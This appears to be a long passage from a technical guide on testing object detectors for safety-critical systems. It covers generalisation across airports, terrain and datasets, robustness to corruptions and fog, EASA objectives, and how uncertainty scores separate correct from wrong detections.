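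The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other generator. Bougacha and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to X-Plane's 3D runway models and textures. A developer with only X-Plane images could therefore have split them correctly by airport, obtained a good score and missed the problem.

The other results fit the same explanation. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps worked fairly well on each other's images, since both generators lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, but did worse on Flight Simulator and Google Earth. Google Earth, which combines satellite pictures with 3D buildings, was the best single source. The detector trained on all five sources had the highest average score. Among the detectors trained with one source left out, only the one without Google Earth beat it on any generator's images, and that was on Flight Simulator.

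The combined detector had about five times as many training images as the single-source ones, so its advantage over them is not due to variety alone. Comparing it with the detectors that lacked one source is fairer, and those differences were smaller.

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, obtained a much better result with X-Plane. They tested detectors on 200 real daytime photographs from eight airports absent from all the training sets. The mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds and multiplied by 100, was 59.0 for a detector trained on 10,000 X-Plane images from 199 airports, 58.6 for one trained on 1,000 real images from 19 airports, and 65.3 for one trained on both. With eight test airports, the difference between the first two is negligible.

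The two studies differ in architecture, number of airports and what they count as a new source. Chigot and colleagues suggest that their detector benefited from earlier training on ordinary photographs. X-Plane images may also resemble real camera images more than they resemble satellite pictures draped over terrain. How well a detector transfers between simulators does not show how well it will transfer to a real camera. LARD 2.0 consists entirely of synthetic images, so a developer still needs real ones for the final test.

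### Runways just outside the ODD

An aircraft approaching one of two parallel runways can be inside the ODD for that runway and slightly outside it for the other. Bougacha and colleagues label the second runway "Extended ODD" if a parameter exceeds its permitted range but stays within twice the limit, for example if the aircraft is 5 degrees off the runway's axis when the limit is 3. The test images contain 53,610 runways inside the ODD and 8,178 in the Extended ODD.

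It is unclear whether a detector should find the margin runways. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector to find only runways inside the ODD and another to find the margin runways as well.

| Training target | mAP, inside-ODD runways | mAP, both kinds | e-mAP | Margin runways found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-ODD only | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.688 | 4,632 (57%) |
| Both kinds | 0.627 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 7,808 (95%) |

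The detector trained on both kinds scores low in the first column largely because the scoring rule counts only inside-ODD runways as correct. Each of the 7,808 margin runways it finds is therefore a false positive. Even a detector that boxed every inside-ODD runway perfectly, but also boxed those 7,808, would have a precision of only 53,610 / 61,418, or 0.87. The other detector found more than half of the margin runways although its training treated them as background, so the boundary of the ODD is hard to learn from images.

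The extended score, e-mAP, is meant to remove this penalty. If I is the set of inside-ODD runways and M the set of margin runways, then

e-mAP = max over all subsets J of M of mAP(I ∪ J)

The evaluator looks at the detector's boxes and then counts as real targets whichever margin runways give the highest score. It may also count none of them, which gives the ordinary inside-ODD mAP. As Bougacha and colleagues point out, e-mAP can therefore never be lower than that mAP.

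The published figures are inconsistent with this rule. The detector trained only on inside-ODD runways has an mAP of 0.697 but an e-mAP of 0.688. Its e-mAP is also lower than its mAP at IoU thresholds of 0.5 (0.965 against 0.967) and 0.75 (0.800 against 0.812). The published e-mAP values for this detector therefore cannot be the maximum in the definition.

The number of runways counted as correct targets for this detector is 58,242, exactly 53,610 plus the 4,632 margin runways it found. The figure for the other detector follows the same pattern, so the evaluation program probably added every margin runway that the detector found, without searching for the best subset.

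Adding a runway to the targets can lower AP even when the detector finds it. Suppose a detector places a confident, accurate box on one inside-ODD runway and a less confident box, with an IoU of 0.6, on a margin runway. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, the second box is a false positive whether or not the margin runway is a target. If the margin runway is left out, AP is 1, because the false positive ranks below the box that found the only target. If it is included, the detector has missed one of two targets and AP drops to 0.5. Loose boxes of this kind would also explain why the shortfall is larger at 0.75 than at 0.5.

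Because of this, the figures do not show which of the two detectors has the higher e-mAP. The published value is 0.6976 for the detector trained on both kinds of runway and 0.688 for the other. However, the other detector's true value is at least 0.6974, and the 0.6976 may also be too low.

A correctly computed e-mAP would still be lenient. It doesn't penalise a detector for missing a margin runway, because the evaluator can leave that runway out, and the two detectors are scored against different targets. A simpler rule is to count any box that matches a margin runway as neither right nor wrong, and to report recall in the margin separately. Every detector then has the same targets, and the developer can decide before the test how much recall in the margin matters.

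### Mine detectors on new terrain

A test on new terrain can also change which detector scores best. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compares 35 detectors for two types of landmine lying on the ground, using video frames of inert or replica mines. All 35 were trained on images from Italy. The familiar test set has 3,743 images from other Italian videos, and the new one has 4,436 images from the United States. The American images serve as a generalisation set because they show the same two types of mine, although Lekhak and colleagues call them out-of-distribution.

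The scores of all 35 detectors fell. The table gives six of them, with mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | mAP, Italy | mAP, United States | Recall, United States | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.397 | 401 |
| YOLO26-X | 0.902 | 0.477 | 0.316 | 190 |
| RF-DETR-L | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.675 | 22 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.575 | 52 |
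| RT-DETR-XL | 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.184 | 110 |
| D-FINE-L | 0.777 | 0.569 | 0.537 | 171 |

YOLOv12-S ranked first in Italy but fifteenth in the United States, while RF-DETR-L rose from eighteenth to first and D-FINE-L from third-last to fifth. A developer who chose by the Italian scores would have picked a detector that misses 60 percent of the mines on the new terrain. RF-DETR-L misses about a third, still far too many to declare an area safe.

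Larger models did not reliably score higher. In the United States, the medium YOLOv12 scored 0.519, while the extra-large version, with three times as many parameters, scored 0.423. Some of RF-DETR-L's lead may come from its backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features, which was pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. This pretraining can't be the whole explanation, since both versions of Faster R-CNN did well without it. Lekhak and colleagues note that their experiments do not isolate the cause.

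The fall cannot be attributed to place alone either, because the American images also differ in viewpoint, distance, and the size and colour of the mines. About 81 percent of them contain a mine, compared with 27 percent of the Italian test images, so there are proportionally fewer empty images in which a detector could raise false alarms. RF-DETR-L's score on the stricter mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds, barely fell, from 0.631 to 0.623. Its boxes apparently fitted the detected mines more closely in the American images, so those images may be easier in some respects.

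Labelling mistakes can also look like a failure to transfer. The dataset's original release swapped the two mine types in the American labels. Five YOLOv8 detectors trained on the original labels averaged 0.101 on the American images, and correcting the swap raised this to 0.350 with the same predictions. When a score collapses at a new site, the developer should check the labels before concluding that the detector failed to transfer.

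Lekhak and colleagues also cite an earlier study of mines in drone images, in which accuracy fell from 99.3 percent on a partly withheld test set to 71.5 percent on a completely withheld one.

### Testing on other datasets

When a developer cannot collect images at new sites, public datasets are a cheap alternative. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of detector separately on four datasets and tested each version on all four. COCO and Objects365 contain everyday photographs, while Cityscapes and BDD100K contain street scenes taken from cars. The table shows mAP averaged over IoU thresholds, counting only classes that the training and test datasets share.

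| Tested on | Trained on COCO | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on Objects365 | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.376 | 0.015 | 0.286 | 0.019 |
| Cityscapes | 0.206 | 0.402 | 0.268 | 0.275 |
| Objects365 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.198 | 0.102 |
| BDD100K | 0.131 | 0.025 | 0.103 | 0.298 |

The paper's discussion describes the rows of this table as the training sets, which contradicts the column headings. The headings are more likely to be right, because each test set gets its best score from the detector trained on the same dataset only if the columns are the training sets.

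On that reading, transfer depends strongly on direction. The BDD100K detector scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, close to its 0.298 on BDD100K, but the Cityscapes detector scored only 0.025 on BDD100K. Both datasets show streets, but BDD100K also includes night, rain and snow. A developer whose ODD is clear daylight would learn little about new places from the 0.025, because much of the drop may come from darkness and weather. Using only the clear daytime images from BDD100K would give that developer a better generalisation set.

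Datasets also name their classes differently, so a detector can lose points for predicting a near-synonym of the correct class name. Chakraborty and colleagues measured this effect by converting each predicted class to the most similar class name in the test dataset. The cross-dataset scores rose by 0.012 to 0.036, so most of the loss remained. This correction doesn't account for other labelling differences, such as whether annotators draw boxes around tiny or half-hidden objects. Class names are less of a problem for a runway or mine detector with one or two classes, but its developer still has to check that the annotators of both datasets followed the same rules for drawing boxes.

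### What a good score supports

A good score is evidence that the detector works in places similar to those in the test. The airports in LARD 2.0 are busy and have clear satellite imagery, so a high score there is weak evidence that the detector will work at a small regional airport. The test also doesn't measure how well the detector works in fog or whether its confidence can be trusted.

The strength of the claim depends on the number of places. The LARD 2.0 test set has 53,610 runway labels inside the ODD but only about 130 airports. If those airports were a random sample and a detector met a fixed standard at all 130, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that the detector would fail at fewer than 2.3 percent of such airports. With the eight airports of Chigot and colleagues, the same result would only show a failure rate below 31 percent.

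An average can hide failures at a few airports just as it can hide failures in fog, so the developer also has to report the score for each airport.

Claims about new image sources are weaker still, because five generators are too few for a useful statistical bound and are not a random sample of all possible sources. The practical solution is to test with the camera the aircraft will carry. If the camera changes, the developer needs new test images from the replacement.

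Images from new places also stop being an independent test once they are used to choose a detector. If a mine-clearance team picks RF-DETR-L because it came first of 35 on the American images, its score of 0.799 is probably a little too high, and the team would need images from a third region to measure how well it works on new ground.

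## The robustness set: degraded images and rare conditions

A robustness set contains images in which something makes the objects harder to detect, such as fog, glare, a dirty lens or an unusual background. It is most informative when it shows the same scenes in good and bad conditions, because any difference in score then comes from the conditions. Nobody can photograph the same scene in clear air and again in fog with everything else unchanged, so developers often alter clear images digitally. They then need evidence that results on the altered images hold in real conditions.

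### Choosing conditions from a risk analysis

A risk analysis gives a more systematic list of difficulties than a developer collecting difficult images, who will tend to include those that come to mind or that a software library offers. To build *WildDash*, an early test set of driving scenes, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues started from a general checklist of more than 1,000 things that can impair computer vision. They kept the entries that apply to single images from a car's camera and grouped them into ten hazards, including blur, overexposure, occlusion, particles in the air (such as fog, rain and snow), and dirt or reflections on the windscreen. They then searched dashcam videos for frames with these hazards and rated each hazard's severity in each frame as none, low or high.

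The ratings allow a separate estimate of each hazard's effect:

impact = 1 − min(S_low, S_high) / max(S_none, S_low)

Here S_low, for example, is the score on frames with low severity. An impact of 0 means the hazard does not lower the score, and 0.5 means it halves the score. The worst hazard had an impact of 0.47 on one of their models, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

These estimates are rough because frames with and without a hazard also show different roads, and the hidden test set had only 141 ordinary frames. For two of the ten hazards, the model scored higher on the severe frames than on frames without the hazard. A checklist helps a developer notice missing conditions, but measuring their effect requires either many more images or matched pairs.

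For a runway detector, the list might include low sun behind the runway, standing water that reflects the sky, raindrops on the windscreen, and snow over the painted markings. The developer also has to decide which of these conditions are inside the ODD, where the detector has to find the runway. A miss may be acceptable outside the ODD, as with the margin runways in LARD 2.0, but the developer still needs to know how quickly performance falls.

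### Corruptions at fixed severities

The usual way to make matched pairs is to apply standard image corruptions. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) adapted 15 of them from earlier work on image classification, including random noise, several types of blur, snow, frost, fog, low contrast and heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, so every test image has 75 altered versions. Applying them to COCO produces COCO-C.

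Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average score over all corruptions and severities:

mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P_c,s

P_c,s is the detector's score under corruption c at severity s, N_c is 15 and N_s is 5. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Faster R-CNN, a common detector at the time, scored 36.3 on clean COCO images and 18.2 on corrupted ones, so its rPC was 50 percent. On Cityscapes, which has many small objects, its clean score was almost the same at 36.4, but its mPC was only 12.2, so its rPC was 33 percent.

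rPC can mislead a developer who uses it to choose a detector. Suppose detector A falls from 0.40 on clean images to 0.20 on corrupted ones, and detector B falls from 0.30 to 0.18. A keeps 50 percent of its score and B keeps 60 percent, so B has the better rPC. But A is better on clean images and also on corrupted ones. B loses less mainly because it had less to lose.

This happened in experiments by Michaelis and colleagues, who trained one Faster R-CNN on ordinary COCO images, one on copies of those images with the textures of random paintings, and one on both.

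| Training images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Painted copies | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |

The detector trained only on painted copies has the highest rPC but the lowest score on both clean and corrupted images. The detector trained on both originals and painted copies is the best choice for corrupted images, though it scores slightly lower on clean images than the one trained only on originals.

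Like any pooled score, mPC can also hide a failure in one condition. A detector that scores 0.30 under each of 14 corruptions and 0 in fog still has an mPC of 0.28.

Scores on COCO-C have risen a lot since 2019. *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an mPC of 55.0 for a detector built on DINOv3, a very large network pretrained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. The paper's figures imply a clean score of about 65.6, so the detector keeps about 84 percent of its clean score on corrupted images. But it takes more than five seconds of GPU time per image, which is far too slow for a landing system.

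### Corruptions for a particular use, alone and combined

General corruptions leave out hazards that matter for a particular vehicle. For autonomous ships, *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds rain, drops on the lens, sun glare and occlusion to the 15 standard corruptions. It also adds six mixtures, such as rain with fog and glare with motion blur, for a total of 25.

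The smallest and largest versions of YOLOv8 both had an mAP of 99.3 on clean ship images at an IoU threshold of 0.5. On corrupted images, the smallest kept 79.1 percent of its score and the largest 85.4 percent. Wang and colleagues trained each detector five times, and the results varied by only about one point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The largest version is slower, at 56 images a second against 153, and its advantage in accuracy appears only on the corrupted images.

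Combined corruptions usually reduced detectors' scores more than single ones. Low contrast reduced the smallest detector's score by 43.0 percent, and low contrast with raindrops reduced it by 59.5 percent. In some images, a detector found the ship despite either corruption alone but missed it when both were present. The loss from a combination could not be predicted by adding or multiplying the separate losses, so the developer has to test combinations directly. The 19 corruptions form 171 possible pairs, and a risk analysis can narrow these down to the pairs that occur in operation.

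### Raising the intensity until the detector fails

Testing at five fixed severities shows how much performance falls, but only roughly where a detector stops working. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, instead increased a simulated condition from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 2.5 percent. At each step they compared the detector's output with its output on the unaltered image. The first failure point for an image is the lowest intensity at which the class changes or the boxes no longer overlap enough. The detector's threshold is the average of these points over all images.

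They used 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, and seven simulated conditions. Faster R-CNN had the highest average threshold over the seven conditions, at 71.9 percent. A model from the Detectron2 library had the lowest, at 39.6 percent. Two generations of YOLO were almost equal:

| Condition | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |
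| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Brightening | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Darkening | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Average | 43.0% | 43.5% |

A safe operating limit should be based on the earliest failures, not the average threshold. Faster R-CNN's average threshold in fog was 70 percent, and Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on the model in thicker fog would be dangerous. But many images fail well before the average. If the failure points followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 points, the figure for the Detectron2 model in fog, one image in twenty would fail below an intensity of 29 percent. A set of 100 images is too small to locate the earliest failures precisely.

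The definition of failure is also lenient because it compares the detector's output on the degraded image with its own output on the clean one. A detector that gives the same wrong answer in clear air and in fog does not fail. Pettersen and Zhu also used only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector could stop detecting a pedestrian and still pass because it kept detecting a lorry.

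The percentages also depend on the simulation software. All four detectors lost confidence sharply at the first step of snow and then partly recovered as the snow got heavier, which real snow is unlikely to cause. The low thresholds for snow may therefore reflect a flaw in the simulation. The 70 percent fog level also doesn't correspond to any known visibility, so a pilot or dispatcher could not use it as a limit. Pettersen and Zhu note that someone would first have to match the intensities to real measurements.

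Fog simulations based on physics avoid this last problem. In fog of density β, the share of an object's contrast that reaches a camera at distance d is

t = e^(−βd)

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/β. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with simulated fog of this kind. The detector scored 36.4 in clear air, 30.2 at a visibility of 600 metres, 25.1 at 300 metres and 18.7 at 150 metres. A developer could compare these figures with a weather report if the simulated fog is realistic.

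### Naturally different images and effective robustness

Another approach is to collect images that already differ from the training data, rather than simulate the differences. For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched the internet for objects from COCO's 80 classes in six unusual conditions or forms: bad weather, paintings, cartoons, tattoos, sketches and handmade objects such as toys and origami. The set has 6,782 images with 26,624 labelled boxes.

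Detectors that do better on COCO usually also do better on COCO-O, so a higher COCO-O score may only reflect a better detector overall. Mao and colleagues therefore fitted a line to the scores of 11 older detectors and used its slope, 0.45, to define effective robustness (ER):

ER = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

A positive ER means a detector does better on the unusual images than its ordinary accuracy predicts. The table gives three of their results and the recent one from Chen and colleagues, with its COCO score derived from the published ER.

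| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Share kept | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 37.4 | 16.4 | 44% | −0.4 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 41% | −1.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | 55% | +4.3 |
| DINOv3-based detector with GramLoop | 65.6 | 66.5 | 101% | +37.0 |

DETR gained 4.6 points over the first detector on COCO but only 0.7 on COCO-O, so most of its improvement did not carry over. Replacing the backbone of Faster R-CNN helped much more.

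Like rPC, ER can rank a detector higher even when it is worse in both conditions. Because the formula has no constant term, ER is positive exactly when a detector keeps more than 45 percent of its score. With the same slope and scores multiplied by 100, detectors A and B from the earlier example would have ERs of 2 and 4.5, so B would again rank higher despite its lower scores. ER helps explain where an improvement comes from, but a developer should still choose a detector by its score in the relevant conditions.

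The newest detector scored, which is based on DINOv3, does slightly better on drawings, tattoos and bad weather than on ordinary photographs. Its 1.7 billion pretraining images probably included many drawings and paintings, so COCO-O may no longer measure how it handles unusual images. Its ER of 37.0 also relies on extending the line far beyond the detectors that Mao and colleagues fitted it to.

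Only the 961 weather images in COCO-O are useful for a runway or railway detector. The first detector in the table scored 25.1 on them, compared with 9.8 on sketches. These images have no matching clear images, so a lower score may come from different scenes as well as from the weather. A developer can apply the idea of ER to more suitable data by testing several detectors on clear and foggy runway images, fitting a line to their scores and looking for detectors above it.

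### Changing one factor at a time

A detector may rely on an object's surroundings as well as on the object itself. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested this with 131,885 altered images made from 4,952 COCO photographs. In some, they rotated, moved, shrank or enlarged one object and filled the gap it left. In others, they kept the objects and replaced the background with a plain colour, a gradient or a blurry pattern. They also placed single objects in front of photographs of other scenes.

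All five detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested responded mainly by missing objects. Rotating an object increased misses by 94 percent on average but false alarms by only 6 percent. Replacing the background with another real scene increased misses by 90 to 227 percent, depending on the detector, but reduced false alarms by 33 to 61 percent. Part of that fall occurred because the new backgrounds were chosen to contain no detectable objects, which left fewer things to mistake for a target.

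Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects. In the least fitting scenes, the share of objects with a sufficiently overlapping box at any confidence fell by 22.5 percent, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3 percent. The detector missed objects mostly because it proposed no box for them. A landing system that failed this way would lose the runway without a low-confidence box to warn the pilot.

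Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked scenes by how well they fit an object, measuring how much more often than chance the two appear together. A pizza fits a pizzeria well and a Zen garden badly. Detectors did best when objects were pasted into scenes in the middle of this scale, and worse at both ends. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors have learned to associate very typical scenes with a particular object size, position and lighting, which a pasted object doesn't have.

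Pasting can itself make an object look odd, so the researchers repeated the analysis on unaltered COCO images. Compared with the middle group, misses were 29 to 66 percent higher in the least fitting scenes and 8 to 23 percent higher in the most typical ones. This shows that pasting didn't create the pattern, but the comparison is less controlled because objects in unusual places may also be smaller or partly hidden.

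The geometric changes do not isolate context perfectly either. Shrinking an object more than doubled the misses, but a smaller object also has fewer pixels and less detail. Rotating only the object also differs from real flight, where a rolling aircraft rotates the whole view.

The benchmark reveals differences between detectors that are not visible in an average score. The five detectors lost almost the same share of their score on COCO-O, between 49.6 and 50.8 percent. In ContextShift, the increase in misses ranged from 23.5 to 71.8 percent. For mine or runway detection, where a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, the increase in misses would be more useful to a developer choosing a detector.

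### Whether an altered image keeps its label

COCO-C uses the original boxes for every corrupted image. This is reasonable for light noise or a small change in brightness, which leave the objects visible and in place. But severe fog can remove an object from the image. If visibility is 1,500 metres and the runway is 3,000 metres away, only 0.05², or 0.25 percent, of the runway's contrast reaches the camera. In an image with 256 levels of brightness, even a white marking on black asphalt would differ from its surroundings by less than one level.

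No detector can find that runway from its appearance, so a miss is no measure of the detector's quality. Any detector that draws a box there must be guessing from the surroundings. But the runway still exists, and a developer who deletes its label could report excellent recall for a system that cannot detect runways in fog. The best solution is probably to keep the label, have people mark which objects they can still see, and report recall both for all objects and for the visible ones. The first figure measures the camera and detector together, and the second allows a fairer comparison between detectors.

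Some corruptions also move or smear an object's edges. The elastic distortion in COCO-C shifts pixels, and zoom blur spreads an outline over several positions, so a box that fits the altered object may not overlap enough with the original label to meet a strict IoU threshold. COCO-P, another COCO-based benchmark, provides separate box labels for each of its altered conditions.

The labels can also influence where simulated damage is placed and how large it is. Wang and colleagues centred their simulated glare on the upper edge of a ship's box and scaled their occluding squares to the size of the ship. This makes the test reliably difficult, but the position of real glare depends on the sun.

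### Whether simulated fog predicts results in real fog

Michaelis and colleagues argue that robustness to synthetic corruptions is connected to robustness in real conditions, because adding painting-style copies of the training images improved both. But the gains on real images were small: from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain, from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. The large gain, from 18.7 to 26.2, came in the densest simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes. The real weather labels were also imprecise, since many of the "rainy" images showed only a wet road.

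A more direct comparison gives less reason for confidence. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) took a detector that accepts class names as text and adapted it to real driving images in five ways. They tested the original and the five adapted versions on Foggy Cityscapes and on photographs of real fog from the DAWN dataset.

| Version of the detector | Simulated fog | Real fog |
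|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 32.6 |
| All weights retrained | 26.9 | 31.6 |
| Only the layers that combine image and text retrained | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| Small trainable additions to the image layers | 25.5 | 35.3 |
| New block linking the image layers | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| Both additions | 28.2 | 34.0 |

All five adapted versions improved in simulated fog, but two got worse in real fog. The rankings in simulated and real fog are nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.14. A developer who retrained the whole detector and tested it only in simulated fog would have reported a clear improvement that did not appear in the photographs of real fog.

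These results don't prove that the simulation is at fault, because the two datasets also differ in their streets, cameras and labelling, and all six versions come from one detector. The adapted versions may have improved on Foggy Cityscapes because they learned about street scenes in general. But the results show that a gain in simulated fog is not sufficient evidence of a gain in real fog.

Simulated fog is still useful for finding weaknesses cheaply and for controlling visibility. The developer should also record some approaches in real fog, with measured visibility, and check that several detectors rank similarly on both sets. For runways, the simulation must account for distance, because fog affects the far end more than the near end. The fog in the 15 standard corruptions is a cloudy pattern applied to the whole image regardless of distance.

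### Training on the tested conditions

Developers have good reason to train a detector on foggy images if it will operate in fog. But if the same software creates the training and test images, the detector can overfit to that software's fog, just as the detector trained only on X-Plane images overfitted to X-Plane's textures.

Michaelis and colleagues ask developers not to train on any of their 15 corruptions. They provide four others for choosing between versions of a detector during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. They cite earlier findings that networks trained on several distortions still perform poorly on new ones.

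Pettersen and Zhu measured the effect of such training on a detector that finds cones for an autonomous racing car. Training on the same seven simulated conditions used in the test raised its average threshold from 83.9 to 89.6 percent. Its threshold in sun flare rose from 65 to 92.5 percent. In snow, however, the original detector reached 72.4 percent and the best of three retrained versions reached only 69.7. Some of the gains may come from extra images of orange cones that the team added at the same time. Two more rounds of training, one with real images of bad conditions, did not raise the average further.

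A detector can also be exposed to a test condition during training without the developer noticing. One of the ship datasets that Wang and colleagues used contains real images with fog and blur. Detectors trained on it were less robust overall than those trained on a dataset of inland waterways, but they did better under simulated fog, motion blur and defocus blur. The developer has to search the ordinary training images for a condition before calling it new to the detector.

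A gain on images that the training method did not create is stronger evidence. Zlotnikov and colleagues added about 11,000 images with altered objects or backgrounds to a YOLO detector's training data. On 990 unaltered images, misses fell by 9 to 21 percent, depending on the type of alteration. The detectors also produced 22 to 36 percent more boxes, so a developer would have to check how many of the extra boxes were false alarms.

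A practical rule is to train with one source of fog and test with another, ideally real photographs. The developer can also exclude an entire family of conditions, such as all kinds of blur, from training. Testing on those conditions then gives some indication of how the detector will perform under a fault nobody anticipated.

### EASA's stability and robustness objectives

EASA distinguishes stability under small fluctuations from robustness in adverse conditions. Objective LM-11 covers the stability of the training process. The developer analyses how the result changes if some training images are replaced, noise or labelling errors enter the data, or training starts from different random values. The developer can do this by training the detector several times and comparing the versions on the robustness set.

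Objective LM-12 requires tests of the trained model throughout the ODD with the fluctuations expected in operation, such as sensor noise. These tests have to cover ordinary, edge and corner cases, so adding noise only to images of a nearby runway would not be enough.

Results from Pathak and colleagues support this requirement. They reduced image resolution by a factor of 16 and found that detectors kept about 60 percent of their score on a collection with mostly large or isolated objects, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. At that reduction, a runway 200 pixels wide still covers about 12 pixels, but a 20-pixel runway shrinks to just over one pixel. A robustness set full of close runways would therefore overstate a detector's robustness at the start of an approach, when the runway is still far away.

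LM-13 covers adverse conditions, including the difficult, out-of-distribution and adversarial cases described earlier. EASA expects formal methods to become useful here. These methods prove mathematically that a model's output stays within set bounds, but they currently seem limited to local checks, such as verifying the output under small changes to a single image.

Under objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10, the developer then repeats the stability and robustness tests on the version of the network that will run on the aircraft. Converting a network for aircraft hardware can change its numerical precision, which might affect detection of a faint runway in haze even if it makes no difference on clear images.

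None of these objectives specifies a severity level or a minimum score. The developer has to derive both from the system's safety assessment and should set them before running the test. An example is a minimum recall at a stated visibility and distance.

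## The uncertainty set: ordinary, shifted and unknown objects

The uncertainty set must include many errors as well as correct detections, because it tests whether a detector's stated uncertainty separates the two. It usually combines ordinary images, images in shifted conditions such as fog, and images of objects that belong to none of the detector's classes.

### Why the set needs errors

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well uncertainty separates wrong boxes from correct ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong box has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the earlier example with three runways, the correct boxes had confidences of 0.95 and 0.70, and the wrong ones had 0.80 and 0.55. If uncertainty is 1 minus confidence,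 the wrong box is more uncertain in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC leaves out the missed runway C because it has no box.

If 980 of 1,000 boxes are correct, only 20 errors are available for estimating the AUROC, so its margin of error is roughly ±0.1. With 500 errors, the margin would be about ±0.02. Including difficult images is an easy way to get more errors.

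However, pooling ordinary and difficult images can make a useless uncertainty estimate look good. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 boxes in clear air, of which 2 percent are wrong, and 1,000 in fog, of which 40 percent are wrong. It gives every box in clear air an uncertainty of 0.1 and every box in fog 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.79 (counting ties as half), although the uncertainty depends only on whether there is fog and does not separate right boxes from wrong ones in either condition. The developer therefore has to score each part separately.

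The behaviour to look for also differs between the parts:

- On ordinary images, confidence should be calibrated and alerts should be rare. This part has to be a representative sample, because extra difficult images would change the share of correct boxes at each confidence level.
- On shifted images, uncertainty should rise with error. A detector that still places its boxes well in light fog has no reason to raise an alert.
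- On unknown objects, the system should reject the input or raise an alert.

### The Self-Aware Object Detection framework

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) combined all three parts in one test. The paper applied it to general detectors trained on COCO and to driving detectors trained on nuImages, which had to find pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles. The detector first accepts or rejects each image, then returns boxes only for the images it accepts.

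| Part | Images | Desired decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45,000 | accept |
| Corrupted, severities 1 and 3 | 2 × 45,000 | accept |
| Corrupted, severity 5 | 45,000 | either |
| Unknown objects only | 110,000 | reject |

The corrupted images are copies of the ordinary ones, each with a randomly chosen corruption such as blur or fog. At severity 5 some objects are no longer visible, so the framework does not penalise a rejection.

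The ordinary images come from Objects365 for the general detectors and BDD100K for the driving detectors, not from the datasets used for training. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 55.0 on nuImages validation images but only 23.2 on the "ordinary" driving images, some of which show night, rain or snow. The ordinary images are therefore closer to a generalisation set, and a developer would still need a sample from the detector's own ODD to check its calibration in normal use.

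### From box uncertainties to one image score

To decide on an image, the detector needs a single uncertainty for the whole scene. Oksuz and colleagues calculate it by averaging 1 minus the confidence over the three most confident boxes.

Using all the boxes works less well because detectors can return up to 100 per image, most of them noise. Suppose one image has boxes with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and another has 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. Both also have 97 boxes at 0.05. The average uncertainty over all 100 boxes is 0.93 for the first image and 0.94 for the second. Over the top three boxes, the averages are 0.15 and 0.75.

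For the general Faster R-CNN, the AUROC for separating ordinary from unknown images was 94.1 percent with the top three boxes and 84.1 percent with the average of all boxes. Adding up the uncertainties gave 20.9 percent, far worse than guessing, probably because ordinary images produce more boxes and so reach a higher total. Two detectors also predicted variances for their box edges, but these separated the images less well than the confidence score did.

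The overall AUROC of 94.1 percent depends heavily on which unknown images the test includes. About 42 percent of them show house numbers, 26 percent show animals such as insects and reptiles, and the rest show everyday objects outside COCO's classes. The AUROC was 99.8 percent for the house numbers, 97.6 percent for the animals and only 83.7 percent for the everyday objects. Unknown objects on an airfield are more likely than house numbers to resemble the known objects, so the 83.7 percent is the most relevant figure for a landing system.

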